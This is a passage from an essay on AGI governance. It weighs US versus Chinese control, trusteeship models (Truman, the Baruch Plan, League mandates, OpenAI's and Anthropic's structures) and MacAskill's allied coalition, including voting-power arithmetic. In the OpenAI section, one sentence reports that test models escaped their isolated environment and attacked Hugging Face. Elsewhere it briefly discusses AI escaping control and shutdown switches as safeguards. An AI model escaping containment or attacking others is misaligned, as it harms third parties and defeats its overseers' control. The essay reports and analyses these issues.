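Even if the United States is an unreliable master, its control may be better than the alternative. The National Interest's *The Present Danger*, a later statement of the case for hegemony, warns that China and Russia would arrange the international system quite differently if American influence declined. Aschenbrenner cites the mass detention of Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and China's threats against Taiwan. He and Amodei both fear that AI would make authoritarian rule permanent. A dictator could replace soldiers and police, who might refuse an order, with machines that obey.

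People abroad also benefit from American institutions they cannot vote for. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled, against the wishes of the president and Congress, that foreign prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention in American courts. It is hard to imagine a Chinese court doing the same. The ruling is probably the best evidence that a democracy would be a safer master for foreigners as well as for its own citizens.

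But a country that respects freedom at home may not respect it abroad. The United States helped overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and it invaded Iraq in 2003. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Its restraint may not show how it would act with AGI, because for most of that time it was much weaker than the United States, and AGI would remove that limit.

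American institutions might not survive AGI unchanged either. Amodei ranks democracies as the second most serious threat because AI tools need so few people to operate them that a government could get around its usual safeguards. He thinks some of these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies. Stanger is mainly concerned with the power of AI companies over Americans, but she also thinks the race with China is a poor reason to concentrate control. She thinks the United States can beat China at the frontier of AI but not at centralisation, because an authoritarian state faces no political consequences at home for concentrating power.

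Chinese companies have also given outsiders strong models whose weights users can keep, which the leading American companies mostly have not done. But the Chinese companies could stop releasing weights at any time, and Beijing would have a strong motive to make them stop if a model gave it a decisive military advantage.

The comparison also depends on where people live. Someone in Taipei has good reason to fear a Chinese AGI more than almost anything else. Neither power has threatened to conquer Nigeria, so the difference between US and Chinese control may be smaller for someone in Lagos. An AGI that escaped its makers' control would endanger both people equally, whichever country had built it.

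On balance, the evidence favours the United States over China, mainly because US courts, press and elections sometimes restrain what the government does abroad. But this does not justify leaving US control unchecked. The government could publish the results of its safety tests, with dangerous details removed, or bind itself by law not to cut off foreign hospitals' access to the AGI without notice. Neither step would give China the lead, so competition with China would not be a reason to refuse both.

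## Holding AGI in trust for humanity

If Congress made it illegal to cut off foreign hospitals from an AGI without notice, giving notice would be a legal duty for American officials rather than a kindness. Trusteeship extends this idea to AGI as a whole. Whoever controlled the system would hold it in trust, with a duty to serve everyone's interests rather than their own. The idea appeals to people who think a world vote is impossible and American goodwill is not enough. An American president and two leading AI companies have described their own power in these terms, so we can check what the promise has meant in practice.

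### What a trust requires

Suppose a man leaves $500,000 to his eight-year-old niece and names her aunt as trustee. The aunt controls the money, and can invest it, pay school fees from it or refuse the girl's requests to spend it. But she owes the girl a duty of loyalty, which courts apply strictly. She normally can't buy a house from the trust, even at a fair price, because she would be both buyer and seller. She must also keep accounts. If she spends the money on a boat for herself, another adult can sue on the girl's behalf, and a court can order the aunt to repay it and appoint a new trustee.

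A trust therefore needs a holder, beneficiaries, a duty of loyalty and someone able to enforce that duty. In 1804 an English court held that a trust failed because it had no one to enforce it. Ann Cracherode had left part of her estate to the Bishop of Durham to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. Nobody accused the bishop of dishonesty, but the judge ruled that "there must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance". Charities are an exception because, although no particular person can claim the money, the attorney general enforces the duty on the public's behalf. An AGI held for all humanity would resemble a charity and would need an equivalent of the attorney general.

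A benevolent hegemon and a good trustee may treat people equally well for years, but people have legal recourse against the trustee if that treatment stops. A girl whose aunt is her trustee, for example, never voted for her aunt but can take her to court. This is why a trustee's power involves much less domination than a kind master's.

A trustee would find it harder to serve humanity than to serve one child. A company could defend releasing AGI early to help the sick, or delaying it to protect everyone, and either choice might be loyal. A judge could most easily enforce the ban on self-dealing. A company that skipped safety tests to beat a rival to market would breach that ban, and so would a government that used access to AGI to extract trade concessions for itself.

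### Truman's "sacred trust" and the Baruch Plan

On 27 October 1945, less than three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, President Truman said of the atomic bomb that "this new power of destruction we regard as a sacred trust", but he gave nobody the power to hold the United States to that trust. According to Time magazine's report, he added that thoughtful people everywhere knew the country would not violate it, because Americans loved peace.

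In June 1946 the Truman administration proposed something closer to a real trust. Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and inspect all other nuclear activity. No great power could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

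The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto. Its worry about the order of these steps was reasonable, since the United States would have kept its bombs while inspectors toured Soviet territory. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

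Even close allies gained little from the sacred trust, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 had cut off most US nuclear cooperation with other countries, including Britain and Canada, which had helped build the bomb.

An AGI project that promised to share control once it was safe would face the same objection the Soviets raised, because it would keep its advantage until the last stage and decide when that stage had come. The Soviet Union ended its dependence on American good faith by testing its own bomb in 1949. Other countries could not end theirs by building their own AGI if the project were able to stop its rivals.

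### What states might owe to foreigners

Eyal Benvenisti, an Israeli international lawyer, gave the idea a modern legal form in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013). He compares a state to the owner of a small flat in a tower block with two hundred families, where nobody can move out. In a summary for the *AJIL Symposium* (2013), he gives three reasons why the owners have duties to their neighbours:

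1. Peoples have a right to govern themselves. If decisions made abroad shape a people's life, and they have no influence over those decisions, their own elections no longer secure that right.

2. All human beings have equal moral worth, so a government that treats foreigners worse than its citizens has to justify the difference.

3. The earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps part of it for itself owes the others an explanation.

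He derives a deliberately small set of duties from these. A state must take foreigners' interests into account and give the people it affects a voice in its decisions. It must accommodate their interests if it loses nothing by doing so, and in a catastrophe it may have to accept some loss. These duties hold even if other states don't do the same.

On Benvenisti's account, the United States would have to publish safety results that it could release at no loss to itself. It might have to accept a year's delay to spare everyone a one-percentage-point risk of death, because such a risk is a potential catastrophe. It would not have to share $680 billion of tax revenue with the world. Because Benvenisti lets governments put their own citizens first, the duties he describes fit a statist's view of the world quite well. They are weaker than the word "trustee" suggests, since a private trustee may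 not favour herself at all.

Legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent start from power instead of effects. In work published from 2009 onwards, they compare a state to a parent. Each holds power over people who are vulnerable to it and can't exercise it themselves, and such power carries authority only if the holder uses it on those people's behalf. A state must therefore rule for the good of its subjects rather than its rulers, treat those subjects as equals, and give proper weight to their interests. Criddle and Fox-Decent use this argument to explain why no treaty can permit slavery or torture.

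If AGI arrives slowly, Benvenisti's theory helps Ngozi more, because it covers anyone an American decision affects. If a project gains the power to rule her, Criddle and Fox-Decent's reasoning demands more, since the project would owe her what a government owes its subjects. Because they base this duty on the power itself, their reasoning also closes a gap in Nagel's theory, under which a ruler that never asked for allegiance might owe less.

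In a 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice used Benvenisti's phrase "trustees of humanity" to describe present generations. But Völkerrechtsblog notes that the court said the underlying principle only guides the reading of other rules and creates no obligation of its own. Benvenisti (2026) argues in *Trustees of Humanity* that the opinion supports his view that sovereignty includes duties to others. Nigeria could cite the opinion in a dispute about AGI, but the opinion gives it no new right to bring one.

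### OpenAI's duty to humanity

OpenAI's 2018 charter states that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act loyally on behalf of someone else. The charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit foundation appoints every director of the company that builds the models and can replace them at any time. The foundation's board fills its own seats. Under terms that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. This comes close to a trustee's duty of loyalty, but only for those decisions.

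The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because it had never imposed its values on the business. Court testimony reported later partly counters his claim. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance, according to a review of the restructuring by two advocacy groups (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

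The same review gives reasons for doubt. As of September 2026, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and there was no public sign that the committee had staff of its own. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs.

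The attorneys general of California and Delaware enforce the arrangement, and both answer to voters in their own states. Ngozi can send them a complaint, as anyone can, but they don't have to act on it. Under one of the conditions, the foundation holds its charitable assets in California for the benefit of Californians. One of the foundation's directors, Adebayo Ogunlesi, was born in Nigeria, but Nigerians did not choose him and cannot remove him.

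### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave partial control of its board to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls it a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Its aim is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their own successors. The Chinese news report *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026) lists Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and Neil Shah, a global health specialist, among the trustees as of October 2026.

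The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. It also gets advance notice of some major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which draws on the company's public filings. After receiving notice, the trustees would have to act through the directors they had elected.

The trustees' power has limits. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that Anthropic's founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company listed its shares in November 2026. A board committee can also reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats and put the matter to a staff vote. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Most employees own shares and so have a financial interest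 in the company, though they may well care about humanity too.

Ngozi has even less chance of enforcing the duty here than at OpenAI. Anthropic itself points out that only stockholders can sue directors. Under Delaware law, directors of this type of company owe members of the public no duty based on the public benefit it promises. Shareholders of a listed company can sue to make directors balance profit against that benefit only if they together own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Owning shares might therefore give some outsiders standing, but only if they were rich or could band together. The trustees owe a duty of their own, but the trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026, so outsiders couldn't check who could enforce that duty.

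### The mandates

The League of Nations Covenant used the words "sacred trust" before Truman did. After the First World War, the victors divided up Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire. Article 22 of the Covenant described the inhabitants as "peoples not yet able to stand by themselves" and their development as "a sacred trust of civilisation". Britain, France, South Africa and other powers ruled the territories under mandates from the League.

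The mandates had some features of a trust. Each ruling power reported every year to a commission in Geneva, and inhabitants could petition the commission, but only through the administration they were complaining about. In 1922 the Bondelswarts, a people in South West Africa, resisted a tax on their dogs. South African forces bombed them from the air and killed about a hundred people. The commission criticised South Africa but had no power to punish it or take the territory away.

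Ethiopia and Liberia later asked the International Court of Justice to rule that apartheid in South West Africa violated the mandate. In 1966 the judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided the case. The court held that the two countries had no legal right of their own regarding how South Africa treated the inhabitants. The inhabitants couldn't bring the case because only states may sue in that court. The territory, now Namibia, became independent in 1990.

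The United States has been a trustee of this kind too. In 1947 it took charge of the Marshall Islands under a UN agreement that required it to protect the islanders' health and land. It conducted 67 nuclear tests there between 1946 and 1958. In 1954, after fallout from one test burned people on Rongelap Atoll, Marshallese petitioners asked the UN to stop the tests. The UN's Trusteeship Council, on which the United States had a seat, recommended precautions and compensation, and the tests continued for four more years.

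In *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2015), Benvenisti acknowledges that the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel used similar ideas to defend colonisation, and that the powers dividing Africa at Berlin in 1885 professed concern for Africans' well-being. He replies that his theory restrains powerful states at home and gives them no licence to rule abroad. He prefers the word "trustee" to alternatives without this colonial history because the history reminds people to be suspicious.

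This is a good defence of a duty to consult Nigerians before a risky decision in Washington. It works less well for an AGI that already governs their lives, because by then restraint at home can't be separated from rule abroad. The mandates also rested on a judgement that the people under them could not yet govern themselves, and the ruling powers had a large say in when that would change. The holder of an AGI could judge everyone else the same way, claiming that nobody else understood the technology, and might never have a reason to revise that judgement.

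### People as objects of beneficence

A newer criticism concerns how AI leaders write about the poor. Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (February 2026) compares two 2024 essays, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and Altman's shorter *The Intelligence Age*. He argues that both present AGI as the next stage of history, and Anthropic and OpenAI as the natural companies to bring it about. People in poor countries appear mainly as future patients and consumers. Barkett calls them "objects of the imaginary's beneficence", with no part in deciding which risks are acceptable or what to build.

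Barkett's evidence is a close reading of two texts, which he acknowledges can't show whether readers accept the vision. It would also be odd to blame Amodei for mentioning malaria, since an essay that ignored poor countries would deserve more criticism. But Barkett identifies that the promise of benefits leaves out any say for the people who would receive them. The aunt in the earlier example may decide what is good for her niece because the girl is eight, but Ngozi is 40 and can decide for herself. Benvenisti similarly thinks that schemes that tax the rich to help the poor still treat the poor as objects if they have no voice.

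### A duty without a vote

Defenders of trusteeship can reply that these failures came from weak enforcement, and that people can hold a trustee to account without electing one. The best American example is the land that the federal government had held in trust for many Native Americans since 1887, collecting the income from it. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a banker from the Blackfeet tribe in Montana, sued because the government could not say how much it owed. It settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion. Native Americans had the vote but were too few to win such a sum through elections. They relied instead on a legal right to an account and a court that the government did not control.

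Reporting, independent review and standing to complain can therefore make a trustee's duty enforceable. They can't give Ngozi a say in choosing the trustee, and they work best when a court can remedy the wrong. Cobell's case took 13 years, but a review of an AGI release would have to finish before the release.

### A test for any AGI trusteeship

Suppose the holder of an AGI makes a decision that profits the holder and endangers Ngozi. Could she find out in time? Could she complain to someone the holder doesn't control? Could that person stop the decision? The table applies these questions to each arrangement, assuming Ngozi lives under it.

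| Arrangement | Could she find out? | Could she complain to someone independent? | Could they stop the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truman's sacred trust | No | No | No |
| Baruch Plan, if adopted | Yes, through inspections | Only through her government | Yes, for nuclear activity the authority ran |
| League mandates | Partly, from annual reports | Yes, but through the administration | No |
| Marshall Islands | Partly | Only to a council that included the trustee | No |
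| OpenAI | Partly | Yes, to two attorneys general who need not act | Possibly, through a court |
| Anthropic | Only what it or the trust publishes | Not as a member of the public | The trust's directors could, but not at her request |

The Baruch Plan compares best, but Nigeria was a British colony in 1946, so Ngozi's grandparents would have had to rely on London to complain on their behalf. Benvenisti's theory would entitle Ngozi to information and a hearing, and Criddle and Fox-Decent's would entitle her to a ruler's full loyalty if the project ruled her. Neither theory creates a court with power over the United States.

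Anthropic and OpenAI could easily do better on this test. People who set up purpose trusts often name someone to enforce them, and Anthropic could likewise name a body to take complaints from any country. OpenAI could give its safety committee its own staff and publish the reasons for each delay. The US government would find the test harder to pass because it would have to let an independent body see secret evaluation results and pause a release.

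Allied governments could act as that body. Ethiopia and Liberia tried to do this for the people of South West Africa but failed because the mandate gave them no right to do so. If a coalition's treaty let any member challenge the project before an independent tribunal for endangering outsiders, Ngozi would gain something from the allies' presence, provided one of them was willing to bring her case.

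## Sharing control with allied democracies

In a coalition project, allied governments would help pay for the AGI and have some say in how it is used, rather than only bringing complaints on other people's behalf. Supporters say this would make the project more legitimate than one the United States ran alone. Nigeria would not be among the allies, so Ngozi would gain only if the allies used their influence in her interest or if their presence made the project less dangerous for everyone.

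### Belfield's allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield proposes that the US government, allied democracies and the leading Western AI companies train the largest models together. He calls a project legitimate if people can and do widely accept its process as fair, appropriate or right, and if it spreads the benefits broadly. He adds that advanced AI may change society so profoundly that it requires democratic consent.

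He ranks an allied project above a private one and an American national one for legitimacy. Several democratically accountable governments would back an allied project, whereas the alternatives would leave a company or a single country making decisions that could affect all of humanity. But a project can rank first among three Western options and still have a weak claim to legitimacy. Forethought lists "less legitimate" among the disadvantages of a coalition compared with a project led by the United Nations.

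Belfield considers consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by funding, and sees a risk in each that decisions would stall or that the other states would outvote the United States. He therefore expects the US government to make the decisions and to notify or consult its allies. The allies could object or leave, options that the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit. This arrangement would give an allied public a hearing but no vote or veto.

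An ally's threat to leave matters only if the project needs that ally. Belfield thinks the project would need several allies, because companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan dominate much of the chip supply chain. These allies could threaten to build a rival project with Europe. He doubts the threat would be fully credible, since the East Asian allies depend on the United States for defence.

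He also compares his project to the American-led programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies shared the costs and had limited access to the technology. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from that programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, although Turkey had paid about $1.4 billion. Allies in his project, though free to leave, might also be expelled.

### MacAskill's treaty

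The philosopher William MacAskill, who designed Forethought's coalition, would give allies more than consultation. The central idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is that other countries should have real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs the project from day to day. MacAskill models the coalition on Intelsat, which set up the first global network of communications satellites.

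Five of the nine founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to the semiconductor industry. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, to make China more likely to join. Taiwan and China could buy in later, as could any other country or a very large company.

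Members would share the profits according to their equity. The table shows what each group would receive per person if the project earned $1 trillion in a year.

| Holder | Share of equity | Population | Profit per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 340 million | about $1,530 |
| The other eight founders | 15% | 420 million | about $360 |
| Non-members in good standing | 10% | up to 7.3 billion | about $14 |
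| For sale to new members | 23% | depends on the buyers | depends on the buyers |

Nigerians would get about $8 each, because MacAskill divides half of the non-members' share equally among countries, which favours small countries. The comparison makes the division look somewhat less fair than it is, because the founders would have paid for their shares and Nigeria would get its share free.

To be in good standing, a country must not attack members and must not train frontier models without the project's permission. Besides the promise to respect its sovereignty, it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models and a fair share of newly valuable resources. A country that broke the rules would lose all trade related to AI.

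MacAskill adds physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill concedes in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* that the United States might not accept the switches.

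### Who would hold the power

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. In 1965 the lawyer John Banzhaf studied the county board of Nassau, New York, where one member had 21 of the 115 votes. A motion needed 58 votes, which any two of the three largest members had together. No motion could pass with only one of those three in favour, so the member with 21 votes could never change a result.

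The Banzhaf index measures each member's share of voting power. A member's count is the number of combinations of yes and no votes by the other members in which its own vote would decide the result. Its share is that count divided by the total of all members' counts.

The United States has 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone, so the other members have no power over those decisions.

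Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. Suppose that every share carries a vote, other states have bought all the shares on sale, and the eight allies hold equal amounts, just under 1.9 percent each.

The United States can then block a decision alone, and any four founders can block one together. The nine founders hold 67 percent of the vote, just over the two-thirds needed to pass a decision without anyone else. The other countries together hold 33 percent, a third of a percentage point too little to block a decision, so their votes matter only when a founder dissents. If Germany votes no, for example, the yes side falls to about 65 percent and needs 1.5 more points from the other members.

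Those points should be easy to find unless the other members vote as a bloc. Assuming that some of them always supply the missing votes, a major decision passes whenever the United States and at least five allies support it. The eight allies can vote in 256 different ways, and the American vote is decisive in the 93 where at least five say yes. Germany's vote is decisive in 35 cases out of 256, when the United States and exactly four of the other seven allies are in favour. The counts for all nine founders add up to 373. The United States has 93 of these, or 25 percent of the power, and each ally has 35, or about 9 percent.

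So Germany would have much more power over major decisions than its 1.9 percent of the votes suggests. But the index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, and allies that need American protection may rarely vote against Washington. The index also doesn't show that the United States can stop any major decision alone, while Germany needs three partners.

MacAskill's figure of 52 percent of the votes is correct only if all equity carries votes. Under his own rules, shares that companies buy do not. The non-members' 10 percent may not either, because his draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members.

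| Shares that carry votes | US share of the votes | Could the US reach two-thirds alone? | When would other countries' votes matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with states buying the 23% | 52% | No | When a founder dissents |
| All but the non-members' 10%, with states buying the 23% | 58% | No | Never |
| All but the 23%, which companies buy | 67.5% | Yes | Never |
| Only the founders' shares | 78% | Yes | They would have no votes |

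If companies bought everything on sale, the requirement that six founders agree would be the only check on the United States. The main proposal includes this requirement, but the draft treaty omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that wording, the US government could deploy a model, remove a country from good standing or amend the treaty without any ally's support. The omission is probably an oversight in a draft that MacAskill calls almost certainly wrong in its details, but allied negotiators would need to correct it.

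Only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would have a seat on the governing board. If the allies divided their 15 percent in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2 percent and no seat, and the Netherlands would be close to the 1 percent threshold. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If members invested that much, a seat would cost more than $10 billion, which is more than a quarter of Nigeria's 2025 federal budget of about $36 billion.

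### What allied publics would gain

In a coalition, the German government could help stop the project from deploying an AGI that Germany thought unsafe, and Lena, a nurse in Leipzig, can vote in German elections. If the United States acted alone, Germany could only protest. A coalition would go some way towards meeting Lena's claim, whether we base it on her being affected or on her being ruled.

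Lena would still have much less say than Dana. Americans make up 45 percent of the founding countries' combined population and would control every ordinary decision. The German government would also have to give up training frontier models outside the project, which would make it more dependent on the United States if the partnership failed. In Belfield's version, the German government would have no formal power at all, so Lena would be relying on Washington wanting to keep Germany in the project.

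For allied publics, the case for a coalition over a US-only project is fairly strong. Their governments would be free to join or stay out, and members could veto certain decisions, including those that most affect the risk of catastrophe.

### Why allies cannot consent for everyone else

Including all eight allies would raise the share of the world's people whose governments take part from 4.2 percent to 9.4 percent. India alone has almost twice as many people as the nine founding countries combined.

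The German government can agree to a risk on Lena's behalf because she and other Germans chose it and can remove it. Ngozi did not choose that government and cannot remove it. If allied consent also covered Ngozi, it is hard to see why American consent would not have covered Lena before Germany joined. The argument for preferring a coalition to the United States alone therefore also implies that a coalition has no authority from the people it leaves out.

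Allies may also gain from a decision that hurts outsiders. Suppose the town that wanted to build the dam invited a third town to share the electricity. The third town's voters might insist on a safer design, which would help everyone downstream, but they would have no reason to save the houses up the valley. Similarly, Germany would have good reason to oppose a reckless deployment. It would have much less reason to oppose charging Nigerian hospitals higher prices, since it would receive some of the profits.

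MacAskill's coalition would also make rules for outsiders. It would limit the models they could train, decide whether they were in good standing, and punish those that were not by ending their trade in AI. Because this is close to governing them, Nigerians would have a claim under the all-subjected principle to a say in these rules, even if the project never became a world government.

MacAskill accepts this when he calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust", but he doubts that the United States would join with less influence. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, a summary of an interview with him, likewise describes the project mainly as safer than a US-only one, not necessarily as ideal. The added safety is a reason for an American president to prefer a coalition, and perhaps for Ngozi to hope for one, but hoping for it would not mean she had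 authorised it.

### More governments to say no

Defenders of a coalition can reply that allied vetoes would protect outsiders even if the allies cared only about themselves. Hadshar and MacAskill mainly worry that one leader could use AGI to become a dictator, which would be a disaster for Ngozi as well as for Dana. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, another edition of their note, gives a simple model in a footnote. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the leader of a democracy will try to take over the project. If four leaders would all have to cooperate, and their characters are independent, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent.

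The leaders of allied democracies may not be independent, however. In a comment on *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the user Ebenezer Dukakis warned that failures could be correlated, because people often have more in common politically with like-minded foreigners than with their opponents at home. If there were a 5 percent chance that one political movement would capture all four governments, the risk would be at least 5 percent, about thirty times the model's figure.

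The model also applies only to decisions that the allies can veto. The United States would make ordinary decisions on its own, so the veto would not protect against a takeover that a president could carry out through ordinary decisions or by seizing the data centres. The shutdown switches therefore matter more than the voting rules, but the United States might refuse to accept them.

Blocking a dictator is also different from blocking a policy that several democracies support. In 2003 Canada, Germany and New Zealand opposed the invasion of Iraq, but the White House's list of supporters included Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Together with the United States, these supporters make up six of MacAskill's nine founders, exactly the number his rule requires. Some of them gave only political support and might have voted differently if their votes had counted. Still,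 the example shows that an attack on an outsider could win enough founders' votes. The outsider's safety would then depend on whether the coalition kept its promise to respect sovereignty.

### Joining later and renegotiating

Another reply is that outsiders could join. MacAskill would invite every country, and rejecting an applicant willing to invest and follow the rules would require a major decision. His arrangement would also be temporary. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Hadshar and MacAskill argue that people would design better institutions after more thought and with AGI's help.

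Intelsat gives these replies some support. It began in 1964 with 11 countries and had more than 80 by 1973, according to SNAC's *International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium*. The American company Comsat started with 61 percent of the votes. The permanent agreement, reproduced in DIPublico's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), opened for signature in August 1971 and capped any member at 40 percent. So the United States gave up a controlling share in an organisation it had led.

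But it had reasons to do so that may not apply to AGI. A telephone satellite is useless without people to call, and other countries controlled their own ground stations and telephone networks. An AGI project that could automate its own supply chain might not need anyone's cooperation. Five years is also a long wait if the project gains a decisive lead within months. By then, the United States could use its veto to reject any permanent terms it disliked, and MacAskill's draft doesn't specify what would happen if the members failed to agree.

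Open membership would give countries that could afford to join a share of the profits and the right to buy advanced chips, but little power. Even if India, Brazil, Nigeria and other developing countries bought every share on sale, their combined 23 percent would be too small to block a major decision.

### From one ruler to eight billion people

Hadshar and MacAskill's most ambitious argument is that extending representation to the rest of the world matters much less than avoiding a dictator. Replacing one ruler with a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more.

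Hadshar and MacAskill count gains in representation in orders of magnitude, starting from a dictatorship. But if the United States remains a democracy, a US-only project would already represent 340 million people. Adding the eight allies multiplies that number by 2.2, a gain of about 0.35 orders of magnitude. Adding the rest of humanity multiplies it by another 10.7, a gain of 1.03. The step from the coalition to all of humanity, which they consider small, is then about three times as large as the step from the United States to the coalition.

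Their conclusion therefore depends on how likely a US-only project is to produce a dictator. Suppose the chance is *p*, and that both a coalition and a global democracy would avoid the danger almost completely. The United States alone scores 8.53 orders of magnitude if it remains democratic and zero if it does not, while the coalition scores 8.88. The coalition's expected gain over the United States is therefore 0.35 + 8.53*p*. This exceeds the further gain of 1.03 from including everyone, as their ranking requires, only if *p* is more than about 8 percent. At 20 percent, the figure in their simple model, the coalition's gain is about twice the gain from including everyone.

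Hadshar and MacAskill use orders of magnitude to compare gains "in terms of increased moral diversity". They value diversity because it makes it more likely that at least some decision-makers are thoughtful, and because people with different moral views can compromise. If the aim is diversity, it makes sense to count each additional million people for less, since most of them will hold views that others have already expressed.

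Population is a poor guide to diversity, though. About a quarter of humanity is Muslim, but Muslims are a small minority in all nine founding countries. A thousand people chosen at random from around the world might well disagree about more things than the 760 million citizens of the founding countries do.

Counting people in orders of magnitude is the wrong way to measure what they are owed. If each person has a claim not to face a risk of death without a say, ten times as many people have ten times as many claims. A coalition would partly meet the claims of 420 million allied citizens but leave those of 7.3 billion outsiders unmet. Ngozi's claim is no weaker because someone in Leipzig already shares her opinions. The argument may show that a coalition is nearly as likely as a global democracy to lead to a good future, but that conclusion concerns results, not what people are owed.

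Hadshar and MacAskill give two further reasons for not including everyone. The first is that even a global democracy would leave most beings with moral status unrepresented, because most of them are animals, digital minds or people not yet born. This is true, but it is no reason to exclude Ngozi, who is alive and can speak for herself. The second is a survey of 24 countries in which, by their count, 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join. That is a reason to put firm constitutional limits on any global body, but wanting a strong leader at home is different from wanting a dictator, especially a foreign one, to rule the whole world.

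### The concert of democracies

Proposals to let a group of democracies act for the world predate the debate about AGI. *Democracies of the World Unite* (Daalder and Lindsay, The American Interest, 2007) called for a Concert of Democracies in which established democracies would act jointly against threats to international security. Senator John McCain made a similar League of Democracies part of his 2008 presidential campaign. Ikenberry and Slaughter, who had proposed a concert themselves, wrote in *Democracies must work in concert* (2008) that supporters of the league wanted it to legitimise American force when the UN would not authorise it. Critics feared that the league would undermine the UN and divide the great powers.

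Carothers (2008), in *Is a League of Democracies a Good Idea?*, argued that a league would rest on a false assumption, that democracies share enough interests to work together on a wide range of global issues. His argument gained support in March 2022, when India and South Africa abstained from the UN General Assembly vote condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine. He also warned that a league might increase foreign suspicion of American motives instead of reducing it. He preferred partnerships for particular problems and stronger support for existing bodies such as the UN.

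His first criticism applies only partly to an AGI coalition, because the coalition would be a partnership for a particular problem. The second applies fully. MacAskill chose the founding countries for their intelligence ties and their place in the chip industry, so outsiders could reasonably see the group as an alliance of countries with bargaining power. Even a coalition of every democracy would exclude most people. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, estimated in 2025 that only 28 percent of humanity lived in democracies. That figure excludes India, which would add 18 percentage points, so whoever decided which countries counted as democracies would also decide whether India's 1.5 billion people had a say.

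The UN is unwieldy, but Carnegie Endowment's *Four Contending US Approaches to Multilateralism* (2023) traces its unequalled legitimacy partly to its universal membership, which a concert of democracies cannot match. Some supporters of a concert tried to narrow this gap by having members also work through the UN, as in one version published by the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute. A stronger plan, also from the Carnegie Council, would offer associate membership to countries that respected basic rights but were not full democracies. The group would consult associate members, but they could not vote on most issues. They would still have more say than countries in good standing would under MacAskill's proposal, which offers them money and promises but does not include consulting them.

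Daalder thought that a league could also restrain the United States. According to IPS News, he argued that it would "socialise" American foreign policy and curb Washington's habit of acting alone. Carothers liked the idea but doubted that McCain wanted anyone to curb that habit.

There is now more reason to doubt that sharing control with allied democracies would work. Carothers (2026), in *America Walks Away from Global Democracy*, finds that the Trump administration values alliances for their near-term benefits to American security and business, and gives little weight to shared democratic values. He quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, saying in Asia in May 2026 that a durable partnership "is not based on idealistic values". Carothers also reports that the administration regularly intervenes in foreign elections to help candidates it favours. If it did so in one of the treaty's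 founding countries, it would be helping to choose a government that was supposed to restrain it. A later administration might return to the older policy, but a treaty would have to survive administrations of both kinds.

### When a coalition would help outsiders

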